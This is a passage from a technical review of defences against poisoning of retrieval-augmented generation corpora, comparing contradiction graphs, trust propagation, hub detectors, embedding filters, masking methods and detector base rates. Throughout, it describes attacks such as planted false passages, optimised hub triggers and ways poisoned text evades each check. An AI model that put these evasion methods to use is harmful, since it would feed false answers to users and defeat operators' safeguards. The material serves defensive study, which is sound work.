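Finding the largest set takes exponential time in general, but 20 passages have only about a million subsets, which a computer can check in milliseconds.

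#### The guarantee

If the contradiction model never errs and fewer than half of the passages are poisoned, the largest consistent set is the set of honest passages. Honest passages do not contradict one another, so they form a consistent set containing more than half of the passages. A consistent set that includes a poisoned passage cannot include any honest one, so it contains fewer than half.

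Shen and colleagues also prove a version that allows errors. Let k be the number of passages and m the number of honest ones. At most a fifth of the k passages may be poisoned. The model may wrongly see a contradiction between two honest answers with a probability below μ/m, where μ is a constant below 1/2. It may miss a contradiction between an honest and a poisoned answer with a probability below

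((1 − μ)m − 1)/((1 + δ)em)

where e is about 2.718 and δ is a constant between 0 and 1. The probability that the chosen set contains a poisoned passage then shrinks exponentially as k grows.

With 20 passages, four of them poisoned, and μ at 1/4, the model can miss up to about 25% of real contradictions, but its rate of false contradictions must stay below 1.6%. A simulation in the paper suggests that the method tolerates more false contradictions than this. With 5% false contradictions and 20% or 40% missed ones, poisoned passages rarely entered the set until about three of ten passages, or seven of 20, were poisoned.

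Two of the theorem's assumptions are harder to meet. One is that the model's errors are independent, but an attacker who finds a wording that hides one contradiction can use it in every passage he plants.

The other assumption is that k counts only relevant passages. Shen and colleagues found the correct answer word for word in 31% of the documents retrieved for Natural Questions, 26% for RealtimeQA (a set of news questions) and 19% for TriviaQA. So if ten documents are retrieved for a typical question from Natural Questions, about three contain the answer. A single poisoned passage alongside those three would make up a quarter of the relevant passages, which is already more than the theorem allows. Some of the other documents may give the answer in different words, so the poisoned share is probably somewhat lower.

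#### The results

Shen and colleagues replaced one of ten documents with a false one, at either the top or the bottom of the ranking. They compared their method with RobustRAG, an earlier defence that extracts keywords from separate answers and keeps the common ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from a small Mistral model:

| Test set and defence | No attack | False document ranked 1st | False document ranked 10th |
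|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, none | 64 | 43 | 17 |
| RealtimeQA, RobustRAG | 56 | 53 | 55 |
| RealtimeQA, ReliabilityRAG | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Natural Questions, none | 56.2 | 56.4 | 41.6 |
| Natural Questions, RobustRAG | 46.4 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Natural Questions, ReliabilityRAG | 60.0 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

Against a single false document, ReliabilityRAG lost almost nothing, and it did not reduce accuracy when there was no attack.

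The method's success may depend less on detecting contradictions than its design suggests. In another test, which used planted instructions instead of false facts, Shen and colleagues reversed each verdict of the contradiction model with a probability of 0.5, making the graph random. With the malicious document ranked tenth, the Mistral model still answered 51% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly, compared with 60% when the verdicts were left unchanged and 12% without a defence. Shen and colleagues present this as evidence that the method tolerates errors well. It also suggests that much of the benefit comes from giving Mistral fewer documents and dropping the irrelevant ones.

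For longer lists, Shen and colleagues draw 20 random samples of two documents each, answer the question from each sample, and look for the largest consistent set of answers. Each document is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked just above it. With 50 documents, the lowest-ranked one has about a 2% chance of appearing in any sample. It was among the selected documents for 0.8% of questions, compared with 61.4% for a malicious document ranked first.

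The sampling method therefore relies heavily on rank. Shen and colleagues justify this by pointing out that search engines have long tried to keep manipulated pages away from the top. A dense retriever lacks this protection because it ranks passages by the similarity that the attacker optimises. Even in the paper's tests, the ranking came from a model that reordered Google's results by relevance.

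### Three passages that tell the same lie

Zhou and colleagues and Shen and colleagues tested their own methods. Li, Guo and Xu (2026) provide an outside comparison in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*. For each of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, they had a language model write three encyclopedia-style passages that gave the same false answer in different words. These passages competed with 50 honest candidates for five places. At least one got in for 94.1% of the questions, and all three did for 52.9%.

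The table counts only questions for which at least one poisoned passage got in. The last column gives the share of correct answers without an attack:

| Defence | Attack success | Correct without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 32.8% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 51.2% | 21.6% |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 31.3% | 29.9% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 27.0% | 21.7% |

ReliabilityRAG did much worse here than in its own paper. The attack succeeded 22.8% of the time with one poisoned passage, 51.9% with two and 59.1% with three. Two poisoned passages out of five could form the largest consistent set because they agreed with each other, while the three clean ones often led to different answers or none.

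However, Li and colleagues simplified ReliabilityRAG. They joined two passages whenever their short answers did not match, without asking a model whether the answers contradicted each other. "Mercury" and "Freddie Mercury" might count as a conflict, which would split the passages that give the correct answer. The full method might do better.

GRADA resisted the attack better than the five-passage illustration suggests. In a smaller test, the attack succeeded 24.5% of the time when GRADA ranked passages only by their similarity to each other. That rate rose to 35.2% as Li and colleagues gave more weight to closeness to the question. They did not test the version that subtracts this closeness as a penalty, which worked best for Zheng and colleagues. Three poisoned passages may also have been too few to dominate the graph.

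Shen and colleagues also tested several malicious documents, but under conditions that were easier for the defense. They first replaced every document that lacked the correct answer with a paraphrase of one that contained it, then planted instructions in the lowest-ranked documents. With four of ten documents attacked, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly, and RobustRAG about 26%. Together, the two papers suggest that ReliabilityRAG tolerates several poisoned passages only if most of the unpoisoned ones contain the answer.

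An attacker gains little from a second and third poisoned passage if there is no defence. When Li and colleagues kept the question and the unpoisoned passages fixed, one poisoned passage succeeded 48.4% of the time, two 54.3% and three 57.8%. The extra passages are useful mainly for beating a defence that checks whether passages agree. They also take little effort to produce, since one request to a language model generated all three.

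### Spreading trust through a whole corpus

A graph of ten retrieved passages leaves out the rest of the collection. In *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li and Chen (2026) build one graph for the whole corpus before anyone asks a question. Their system, TrustPropRAG, is the most similar to TrustRank because it also starts from documents that people have judged.

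The graph has supporting and contradicting edges. Documents from the same source support each other, and a model adds further edges of both kinds by comparing texts. Users' reactions to earlier answers supply the judgements, in the form of a target y of 0.9 for a reliable document and 0.1 for an unreliable one. The system then chooses a trust score τ between 0 and 1 for every document so as to minimise the sum of three parts:

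- For each supporting edge, w × (τᵢ − τⱼ)², which is zero when both documents have the same score.
- For each contradicting edge, w × (τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)², which is zero when the two scores add up to 1.
- For each judged document, (τᵢ − yᵢ)², which keeps its score near the target.

Here w is the model's confidence in the edge. Suppose a user has marked document A as reliable, A supports B, and B contradicts C. The sum is zero when A and B have scores of 0.9 and C has 0.1. The judgement about A therefore affects C's score, although nobody compared the two documents. Li and Chen prove a limit on how much one judgement can change a distant document's score, and the limit shrinks with every step along the graph. At query time, the system ranks documents by 0.6 times trust plus 0.4 times similarity to the question, and gives the language model the trust scores along with the documents.

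Li and Chen gave judgements on 30% of the documents, in collections where half of the questions had false documents written by PoisonedRAG's method. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on MS MARCO and Natural Questions:

| System | Answers containing the correct one | True documents in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 31% | 51% |
| Judgements without a graph | 36% | 62% |
| Judgements spread along text edges | 44% | 79% |
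| Text and source edges | 49% | 92% |

The row for text edges is the fairest measure of the method. MS MARCO and Natural Questions do not record sources, so Li and Chen invented them and never put a true and a false document in the same source group, which meant that a judgement on one document revealed whether the rest of its group were true. With text edges alone, spreading the judgements still added eight percentage points to accuracy, even though the edges were poor. On MS MARCO, the model found only 18% of the contradictions, and 65% of those it reported were real.

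Scale is the main obstacle. The test collections had between 805 and 1,037 documents, and comparing all pairs took 10 to 18 minutes. At that speed, doing the same for the roughly 2.7 million passages in the Natural Questions corpus would take over 200 years, so an operator would have to compare each passage only with its nearest neighbours. Judging 30% of that corpus would mean about 800,000 judgements, compared with 178 seed sites for TrustRank. Li and Chen found that judging 10% of the documents brought most of the improvement, but in this corpus that would still be about 270,000 passages.

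An attacker can also exploit the formula for contradictions. Suppose users have marked a true document as reliable, with a score of 0.9. A lie that contradicts it gets 0.1. The attacker then plants a second, absurd document that contradicts both, and users mark it as unreliable. If all the edges have equal weight, the best score for the original lie rises to 0.5, because contradicting an untrustworthy document counts in its favour. Two documents that contradict each other can both be false, but the formula penalises low scores for both. Li and Chen did not test an attack of this kind.

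### Why resemblance is weaker evidence than a link

TrustRank worked because reputable pages seldom linked to spam and spammers could not edit most pages. Graphs built from text partly preserve the first condition, because honest passages seldom give the attacker's false answer. If a false passage contradicts several honest ones, that is evidence against it, and an attacker who wants a different answer cannot easily avoid the contradiction. Shen and colleagues make this argument for their method, and it is a good one when enough honest passages answer the question.

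That condition holds much less well in a graph built from similarity. An honest article and a copy with one false name have nearly the same embedding. Several attacks described earlier begin with a real document and change or add a few words, so the resulting passage would still resemble the other results. Zheng and colleagues did not test GRADA on any of these attacks, but on ones whose passages had little in common with honest text.

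Similarity edges don't meet the second condition. A web spammer who copied a university's page gained no link from the university. But similarity is symmetric, so an attacker who plants a passage resembling an honest one creates an edge from the honest passage without editing it. The honest passage then passes score to the planted one. Supporting edges in TrustPropRAG have the same weakness, because a planted document that repeats a trusted article and adds one lie may count as supported by the article.

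Attackers can also adapt to contradiction checks. Shen and colleagues tried an attack that makes the language model answer "A or B", where A is the correct answer and B the attacker's. The contradiction model rarely flags such an answer. With the malicious document ranked first among 50, it entered the selected set for 72.4% of questions, up from 61.4%. But accuracy did not fall, because the language model usually answered just A.

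That was a single hand-made trick, and a more thorough attacker may do better. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) combines several layers of defence, including a reranker and a check for agreement among passages. It cut the success rate of the original PoisonedRAG attack from 79% to 1% on the full Natural Questions corpus. However, attacks adapted to the defence showed that poisoned text could mislead both of these layers together, because they judged the same retrieved passages.

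A graph of passages is much more useful if there is an independent reason to trust at least one of them. GRADA's formula gives every passage the same fixed amount, (1 − d)/n. Zheng and colleagues also tried giving more to passages closer to the question, but poisoned passages then ranked higher. An operator could instead follow TrustRank and give the whole fixed amount to trusted passages.

In the earlier example, five tightly matched poisoned passages scored 0.104 each and five honest ones scored 0.096. If a single honest passage, say from a national health service, receives the entire 0.15, it scores 0.22, the other four honest passages score 0.091 each, and the poisoned ones score 0.083. One trusted passage is enough to rank all five honest passages above the poisoned ones, because the other four resemble it more than the poisoned ones do.

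The trust has to come from something the attacker did not write, such as links to the site, a record of who uploaded the file or users' judgements. Such trust would not help against a planted passage that closely copies the trusted one. On an obscure question, there may be no trusted passage among the ten, which leaves the operator with two internally consistent groups of text.

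## Can the geometry of the embeddings expose a poisoned passage?

A dense retriever returns a poisoned passage because the passage's embedding is close to the query's. The operator has every embedding in the index and can check each one's position without knowing who wrote the passage. An attacker can reword a passage to get past a fluency filter, but its embedding must stay close to the query's for the passage to be retrieved.

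### Counting hubs

A hub is a passage that ranks among the k nearest results for an unusually large number of queries. To find hubs, a program runs many sample queries and counts how often each passage appears in those results. This count resembles a web page's number of incoming links, with each retrieval treated as a link from the query to the passage. But retrievals follow automatically from the embeddings rather than from a person's decision to link, so a high count is not an endorsement.

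The number of queries that retrieve a passage is useful because a passage made for many queries has to appear in the results for many queries. The attacker can lower this number only by reaching fewer queries.

Hubs also arise without an attacker, because in spaces with hundreds of dimensions a few points tend to lie near many others. *HypRAG* (2026) reports a test that retrieved the top ten results for each of 6,980 queries from 100,000 MS MARCO passages. The queries returned only 69,800 results in total, so at least 30% of the passages could not appear. With one method of building the embeddings, 97.45% never appeared, and the remaining 2,550 or so appeared an average of 27 times each.

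Planted hubs are usually much stronger than natural ones. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024), which studies searches across text, images and sound, one planted item ranked first for 21,136 queries, while the strongest natural hub in the same collection ranked first for 102. In the collection with the smallest gap, the planted hub was only 1.9 times as strong as the natural one.

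### The Adversarial Hubness Detector

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scanner from Cisco and its partners. The scanner groups the corpus into clusters of similar embeddings, then uses the centre of each cluster and the embeddings of randomly chosen passages as queries. It therefore doesn't need a log of users' queries, though the operator can add real ones. A passage gets more credit for ranking high in a query's results or matching the query very closely than for barely making the results.

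The scanner then converts each passage's count into a robust z-score, which measures how far the count lies from the typical one. In its usual form, the formula is

z = (count − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance between the counts and their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable to an ordinary z-score when the counts follow a bell curve.

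Suppose nine passages have hit counts of 8, 12, 16, 18, 20, 22, 26, 30 and 300. The median is 20. The counts' distances from the median are 12, 8, 4, 2, 0, 2, 6, 10 and 280, and the median of those distances is 6. The passage with 26 hits gets a z-score of 6/8.9, or 0.67, and the hub, with 300 hits, gets 280/8.9, or 31.5. An ordinary z-score, which uses the mean and the standard deviation, would give the hub only 2.8, because the hub inflates both. The scanner treats passages with scores above 5 as potential threats.

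A popular passage on one subject can also have a high count, so the scanner measures how widely the hits spread over clusters of queries. It uses entropy, divided by its maximum:

spread = −Σ p(c) log p(c) / log C

Here p(c) is the share of the passage's hits that come from cluster c, and C is the number of clusters. The spread is 0 if all hits come from one cluster and 1 if every cluster supplies the same number. With four clusters of queries, the two passages compare as follows:

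| | Normal passage | Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Hits from cooking, law, sport, medicine | 25, 0, 1, 0 | 110, 90, 60, 40 |
| Z-score | 0.67 | 31.5 |
| Spread | 0.12 | 0.95 |

Another score measures whether a passage still appears in the results when the scanner adds random noise to the queries. The scanner combines the scores using fixed weights, with the largest weight on the z-score.

#### What it found

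Habler and colleagues planted ten hubs in each of two image collections of about 5,000 items, and five in a financial text collection of the same size. With an alert budget (the share of items flagged for a person to review) of 0.2%, the scanner flagged ten items in each image collection and found nine of the ten hubs. At 0.4%, it flagged 20 items and found all ten hubs, so half of the flagged items were false alarms. In the text collection, the five highest-scoring items were the five hubs.

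On one of the image collections, the z-score alone found 80% of the hubs at the 0.2% budget, and adding the spread raised this to 100%. The full set of scores found 90%, so the other scores didn't help on this collection, although the difference between 90% and 100% is just one hub.

The researchers optimised the planted hubs directly as embeddings, without generating any text to produce them. A real attacker has to find words whose embedding is close to the ideal one, so the attacker's hubs may be weaker and harder to detect.

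Habler and colleagues also scanned a million MS MARCO passages without planting anything, to see how high ordinary text scores. The combined score was below 2.3 for 99% of the passages and below 5.0 for 99.9%, and none reached 10. The hubs in the small collections had scored 13 to 17. This suggests that a cut-off of 10 would cause few false alarms, but the test did not measure whether the scanner can find a hub among a million passages.

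Scale also affects the z-score. The scans of the small collections used 10,000 queries and the top 20 results for each. In a collection of a million passages, those queries would fill only 200,000 result places, so at least 800,000 passages would have a count of zero. The median and the MAD would both be zero, and the formula would divide by zero unless the program set a minimum for the MAD or used far more queries.

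#### Hubs for a single topic

A scan of the whole collection can miss hubs made for one topic. Habler and colleagues planted ten of these in a collection that also contained 15 harmless hubs with hits from many topics. When the scan could flag only ten items, it found none of the planted hubs because harmless ones filled the list. When it used only queries on the attacked topic, it found all ten.

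The harmful hubs had still scored higher than almost all other items. The fixed budget caused the failure, so a score cut-off might have avoided it. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, tested such a cut-off on 100,000 financial and medical documents. Their program compares each new document with 5,571 sample queries and rejects it if it would enter the top ten for too many of them. They set the cut-off to reject 1% of honest documents, which meant rejecting any document that reached the top ten for four or more queries.

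This check caught every planted hub at the paper's main setting, including those for a single topic. It caught an average of 91% of hubs made of actual text, but only 79% in the worst of five runs. Separate checks for each topic did not reliably improve the results. Pathak and Sharma also ran Cisco's scanner on their data, and it found all the hubs with or without topic scans.

They think the whole-collection count works because embeddings of different topics still point in broadly similar directions, so a document close to all the queries on one topic is also close to some queries on others. The exception was a set of coronavirus research papers with only 50 queries, where a hub could dominate the topic and escape both kinds of check.

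Rare topics may be a larger problem in a general search engine. In MS MARCO's half a million search queries, Ben-Tov and Sharif found 123 about Harry Potter. A random sample of 10,000 queries would contain two or three of them, so a passage that appeared in every Harry Potter search would get a count that low unless it also appeared for other subjects. An operator could scan that topic separately, but would have to guess which topics an attacker might choose.

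The false alarms also matter more than a rate of 1% suggests. Pathak and Sharma's check flagged about 1% of randomly chosen documents and of general overviews, but 86% of natural hubs, which they defined as the 1% of documents that appeared most often in search results. An operator who deleted everything the check flagged would lose many of the documents the system returns most often. Pathak and Sharma conclude that the count cannot separate natural hubs from planted ones and that somebody would have to check where the documents came from.

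### Long embeddings

GASLITE, the attack by Ben-Tov and Sharif, builds hubs for a subject out of real text. It averages the embeddings of sample queries and searches for a trigger that maximizes the passage's similarity to that average. In each round, it uses the retriever's parameters to estimate which tokens would raise the similarity, picks 20 positions in the trigger and tries up to 128 replacements at each. It also discards any token sequence that would change when converted to text and back, because an attacker has to plant the passage as text. The older attack by Zhong and colleagues lost much of its effectiveness in this conversion.

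Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine retrievers on MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages:

| Target | Planted passages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One known question | 1 | Ranked first every time on all nine |
| Unseen questions on one subject | 10 | In the top ten for over half, on six of the nine |
| Unseen questions on any subject | 100 | In the top ten for 5% to 20% on most |

In another test, they invented a phone brand and planted ten passages promoting it. The brand then appeared in the top ten for 76% of unseen questions about buying a phone. Apple's products, which about 115,000 passages in the corpus mentioned, appeared for 75%.

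Contriever was by far the easiest target. A single planted passage reached the top ten for every unseen question on a subject. Contriever ranks by dot product, which equals the cosine multiplied by the lengths of the two embeddings, so a long embedding can make up for a low cosine. If an ordinary passage's embedding has a length of 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with the query, a planted passage whose embedding is three times as long needs a cosine of only 0.27 to outrank it. In the single-question tests, GASLITE's passages averaged a dot product of 3.45 with Contriever, compared with 1.41 for passages that contained a copy of the question.

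An operator can therefore filter out unusually long embeddings. Ben-Tov and Sharif set the cut-off at the length of the longest legitimate embedding, so the filter removed no legitimate passages. The filter stopped the ordinary attack on a version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO. They then changed the attack to penalise long embeddings. With the filter in place, the new passages reached the top ten for 9.6% of unseen questions, while passages from older attacks did so for almost none.

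Evading this filter reduces GASLITE's success much more than evading a perplexity filter, which left most of it intact. A shorter embedding directly lowers the dot product, whereas a more fluent trigger may have nearly the same embedding as a clumsy one. Ben-Tov and Sharif expect further work could improve the evasive version.

The filter doesn't work for retrievers that rank by cosine similarity, because cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding. Some of these retrievers are also easy to attack, including E5, which Ben-Tov and Sharif used in the test with the invented phone brand.

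### Crowded embedding spaces

E5 was consistently easier to attack than MiniLM, another retriever that uses cosine similarity. Ben-Tov and Sharif connect this to anisotropy, which means that embeddings crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading evenly in all directions. Random texts have a high cosine similarity in E5, whereas it would be close to zero if embeddings were spread evenly across 768 dimensions.

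Crowding could help an attacker by letting one passage sit close to many queries. If a large set of query embeddings of length 1 has an average pairwise cosine of c, a passage pointing in their average direction has an average cosine of √c with them. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) measured c at 0.061 for MiniLM and 0.740 for a large version of E5. A passage in the average direction would have an average cosine of about 0.25 with MiniLM's queries and 0.86 with E5's.

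But legitimate passages also lie closer to every query in a crowded space, so the planted passage must be even closer to outrank them. Ben-Tov and Sharif report a correlation across a handful of models but do not settle its cause. The models also differ in size and training, which could explain part of the correlation.

Crowding may also make hubs harder to detect. Pathak and Sharma tested their check on five models. It found all the hubs for a single topic on four of them, but only 58% on the large version of E5, the most crowded model.

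### Changing the text or the model slightly

A genuine answer usually matches a question because of many of its words, whereas a passage with a trigger may match because of a few tokens. Several defences therefore make small changes to the text or the retriever and check whether the passage still matches.

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) proposes two such methods. RAGMask starts with more retrieved passages than the language model needs. It hides one short segment of a passage at a time and remeasures the passage's similarity to the query. If the similarity drops by more than a set amount, RAGMask deletes that segment. It then ranks the shortened passages.

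Suppose a passage has a similarity of 0.80 to the query and the permitted drop is 0.10. Hiding an ordinary sentence lowers the similarity to 0.78, so RAGMask keeps it. Hiding the trigger lowers the similarity to 0.50, so RAGMask removes the trigger and the passage ranks lower. The same rule could remove the one name that makes a legitimate passage relevant.

RAGPart splits each document into fragments, embeds each one, and averages the embeddings in different combinations. Five fragments taken three at a time give ten combinations. The system searches with each combination and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results.

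For example, a trigger might give one fragment a similarity of 0.9 to the query, while the document's other four fragments have 0.2. A combination of three fragments then averages 0.43 with the trigger and 0.2 without it. A legitimate document whose fragments all have a similarity of 0.6 scores higher than both. The system must average after computing the embeddings, because if it joined the text of the three fragments first, the trigger could dominate the embedding of the whole.

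Pathmanathan and colleagues tested RAGPart and RAGMask with four retrievers on Natural Questions and a financial collection. Their attacks included optimised tokens, such tokens scattered through the document, a copied question, and paraphrases by a language model trained to make a document rank for the query. Both defences made all these attacks less successful. RAGPart was slightly better at keeping poisoned documents out, and RAGMask lost fewer of the legitimate documents that answered the question.

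The test made the defender's task easier in one respect, because the attacker started with random documents unrelated to the question, which had little chance of ranking without a trigger. A false answer on the right subject often ranks well without one, as Zou and colleagues found when they planted PoisonedRAG's payloads alone.

Both methods also take extra computation. RAGPart with five fragments needs ten sets of embeddings for the whole corpus. RAGMask stores nothing extra, but it reruns the retriever for each hidden segment. A 200-token passage with 10-token segments needs 20 runs.

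#### Randomly switching off parts of the retriever

Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, test a match about 20 times, each time hiding random tokens and switching off random parts of the retriever. They don't compare the similarities directly. For each run, they calculate the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the similarity would respond to small changes in some of the retriever's parameters. If the gradients g point in different directions from run to run, the match probably depends on something that the random changes sometimes remove. The measure of agreement is

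Rep = |average of g| / √(average of |g|²)

Rep is 1 if all the gradients are identical. If one run gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), so Rep is the length of that vector, 0.71. ProGRank computes a penalty of −ln(Rep), which is 0.35 in this example, and a second penalty that depends on the runs that deviate most. It multiplies both by a weight that is larger for passages with high similarity, then subtracts them from the passage's similarity.

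The table shows how often a language model judged the attack successful, averaged over three attacks. GRADA is the defence by Zheng and colleagues that ranks passages by their similarity to each other.

| Test set | No defence | GRADA | ProGRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 91.2% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Natural Questions | 75.6% | 5.5% | 0% |
| MS MARCO | 89.1% | 2.7% | 0% |

When Yin and colleagues adapted the attacks to ProGRank, their success rate rose to only 2–3%. ProGRank took 4.7 seconds per question, compared with 0.9 for GRADA.

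Without an attack, ProGRank lowered answer quality on HotpotQA from 0.440 to 0.304, where 1 is perfect, and lowered it slightly on MS MARCO. A likely reason is that the penalties can outweigh relevance. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, but the second penalty can approach 6 before weighting, and its weight is about one half for most passages.

The tests were also small, with 100 questions per test set and 50 unpoisoned passages per question. Yin and colleagues used a version of PoisonedRAG that replaces tokens in the copied question, which creates the fragile matches ProGRank is designed to detect. A fluent false answer with no optimised tokens could be as stable as a true one, and Yin and colleagues do not claim that every poisoned passage is unstable.

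#### Why hubs can be stable

Cisco's scanner appears to assume the opposite, since it treats a passage as more suspicious if it is still retrieved after the scanner adds random noise to the queries. This noise doesn't move the passage's embedding, and a hub in the middle of a large group of queries stays close to them when each one moves a little. ProGRank and RAGMask instead change the passage's text or how the retriever encodes it, which can move the embedding away from that position.

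A planted string could therefore pass one test and fail the other, because its embedding may be very well placed only as long as the string contains exactly the right tokens. Nobody has run both tests on the same passages. Cisco's test hubs were embeddings without text, so there were no tokens to hide, and each ProGRank test passage targeted a single question.

Some hubs are unstable even in Cisco's sense. The optimised hubs lost less than 4% of their hits under noise, but hubs made by averaging the embeddings of different documents lost up to 68%. Habler and colleagues present this instability as a way to catch the averaged hubs, but their formula raises the score of stable passages instead. An operator would also need to flag unusually low stability, but normal passages tend to lose hits under noise too.

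### A passage for a single question

An attacker who wants to change the answer to one question doesn't need a hub. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma attacked their own check in this way. For each of 10,200 queries, they tried to add an embedding identical to the query's, the closest possible match. The check admitted 50.6% of these embeddings. The rest passed after a small move away from the centre of all the queries, and typically still had a cosine similarity of 0.986 with their target. A legitimate document needed only about 0.68 to enter the top ten.

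Ten such embeddings, each slightly different, took nearly all of the top ten places. Pathak and Sharma then wrote ten ordinary passages for each target, each containing the words of the query followed by a false claim. All ten got past the check and filled the results, and the language model repeated the claim for 88% of the targets.

On a second corpus of general web text, the check admitted a single planted embedding for 89.9% of queries. Pathak and Sharma conclude that evenly spread embeddings help this attacker, whereas Ben-Tov and Sharif found that crowding helps an attacker who targets a whole subject. Both could be true, because in a crowded space a passage close to one query is also close to others, which extends a hub's reach but makes a narrowly aimed passage easier to notice. But the five models compared show no steady trend. The check admitted single embeddings for 61% of queries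 on MiniLM, the model with the most evenly spread embeddings, and 78% on GTE-large, the second most crowded.

Ten nearly identical passages that arrive together are easy to spot. But the attacker can spread their embeddings out until they resemble a normal batch of documents on one subject, while keeping each passage's cosine similarity to the query at about 0.92. These passages still held an average of 4.5 of the ten places against a combination of checks for such groups.

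Pathak and Sharma also prove a limit for any detector that sees only the new embeddings and a fixed set of sample queries. The share of attacks it catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most the total variation distance between attacks and honest batches. This distance is the largest difference between the probability of any set of outcomes under an attack and its probability under an honest batch. If the distance is zero, the detector can do no better than flag batches at random.

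They trained a classifier on thousands of batches to estimate the distance. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 4.2% of the attacks and flagged 3.8% of the honest batches in the same region of the embedding space. However, the researchers had created those honest batches by moving the embeddings of real documents to places where an attack could pass. When the real documents were left in their natural positions, the classifier separated them perfectly from the attacks, even when they covered obscure topics. The practical limit therefore depends on how often honest users upload documents in such places, which the researchers did not measure.

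A detector that also looked at users' queries did much better. It flagged groups of new documents that almost no queries other than the target retrieved, and it caught all 300 attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. An attacker could evade it by waiting until the documents were no longer new, sending queries themselves, or choosing a popular question.

Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document that answers "What is the capital of France?" with "The capital of France is Berlin". It need not be retrieved for more queries than the true answer or have a longer embedding, and it has no trigger for RAGMask to remove. Many people ask the question, so there is also plenty of demand for documents that answer it. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that no defence can catch such a document at the retrieval stage, because retrievers learn which texts are similar in meaning, not which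 are true.

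## Where should the checks run when one passage in a million is poisoned?

Many of the detectors described so far wrongly flag 1% or more of honest passages. Whether an operator can live with that depends on how rare poisoned passages are. Let π be the share of passages that are poisoned, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false positive rate. The detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are right, is

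precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The boosted decision trees of Ntoulas and colleagues found 86.2% of the spam in their sample and wrongly flagged 199 of 14,804 honest pages, or 1.34%. The table applies these two error rates to rarer attacks:

| What the detector checks | Poisoned | Right alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 17,168 pages of 2006 | 2,364 | 2,037 | 199 | 91% |
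| A corpus of 8 million passages | 10 | 8.6 | 107,500 | 0.008% |
| Ten passages retrieved for an attacked question | 1 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 88% |
| Ten passages for each of 1,000 questions, one of them attacked | 1 | 0.86 | 134 | 0.6% |

This is only an illustration. It relies on two unlikely assumptions, that error rates measured on web pages also hold for short passages and that attackers have not adapted to the detector.

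In the corpus of 8 million passages, about one alarm in 12,500 is correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about one in a million. A test on 14,804 pages is too small to confirm that rate. To be 95% confident of it, a tester would have to run the detector on about 3 million clean passages without a false alarm.

The 88% precision from checking only the retrieved passages applies only if somebody has attacked the question being asked. If attackers target one question in 1,000, precision falls to 0.6%, which is still about 80 times higher than when checking the whole corpus.

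False alarms also do less harm at retrieval. Deleting a clean passage from the index removes it for every future question, whereas a system that checks at retrieval can skip it for one question and use the eleventh result instead. At the 2006 error rates, the system would skip at least one clean passage for about 13% of unattacked questions.

### Alert budgets

An operator can also fix the number of alarms in advance. Habler and colleagues used an alert budget of 0.2% for their hub scanner, so a person had to review ten items in a collection of about 5,000. In a corpus of a million passages, the same budget means 2,000 reviews, or about 67 hours of work at two minutes each. If ten passages are poisoned and the scanner flags all ten, 99.5% of the reviews are still of clean passages.

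With a fixed alarm budget, a scanner flags the same number of passages whether or not anyone has attacked. By default, the scanner labels the top 1% of items as high risk, which would be 10,000 passages in a clean corpus of a million.

A fixed cut-off avoids this when planted passages score far above honest ones, as the hubs did in the scanner's tests. A cut-off of 10 would have raised no false alarms among a million ordinary passages, which suggests a true rate below about three in a million. That would be low enough for a large corpus. But the scanner looks for hubs, so it doesn't help with a passage written for one question.

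Hubs are no harder for the scanner to rank when they are rare. Its hub count perfectly separated planted items from legitimate ones when planted items made up at most 2% of a collection. When attackers supplied 30% of the collection, the average AUC over five collections fell to 0.82, because the planted items had shifted the scores the scanner treats as normal.

### What each stage can use

Tran and colleagues sort defences by where they act: at retrieval, at reranking, during generation, or after someone finds a bad answer. They count corpus cleaning as part of retrieval, but checks on entry and scans of the index differ enough to list separately.

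| Stage | Information available | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to the corpus | Source, original layout, other documents arriving at the same time | Delay before new text is searchable |
| Scan of the index | All embeddings and the results of sample queries | Repeated searches, and exposure between scans |
| Retrieval | The user's question, the passages found, and other questions that retrieve them | Work on every question, or a log of queries |
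| Reranking | Question and passage read together, for perhaps 100 candidates | One run of a second model per candidate |
| Generation | Each passage's effect on the language model | Extra runs of the language model |

Tracing a bad answer back to its source avoids most of the base-rate problem, because the investigator already knows that something went wrong and has only a few passages to examine. But tracing can start only after a user reports a false answer, and by then the attack has worked at least once.

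### Checks on entry

A check on entry examines each passage once. At the 2006 rates, an operator who adds 10,000 honest passages a day would get about 134 false alarms daily. The alarms are no more reliable than those from a scan of the whole corpus, but they arrive in smaller batches and at a time when the operator can still ask the uploader about the document.

The checks can take little time compared with indexing. Pathak and Sharma measured 0.29 milliseconds per document for their checks on groups of new documents, and 2.97 milliseconds to insert a document into the index. But operators often split large indexes into shards, which hold different documents. If the checks run separately on each shard's new documents, they will miss a group of ten poisoned passages that an attacker has spread across ten shards.

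A system can check documents before or after it makes them searchable. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, compared the options on a corpus of 600 newsgroup posts with an overloaded checker. The table counts how often poisoned passages came up for the targeted queries:

| Policy | Poisoned retrievals (median) |
|---|---|
| No checks | 49 |
| Searchable while waiting for the check | 34 |
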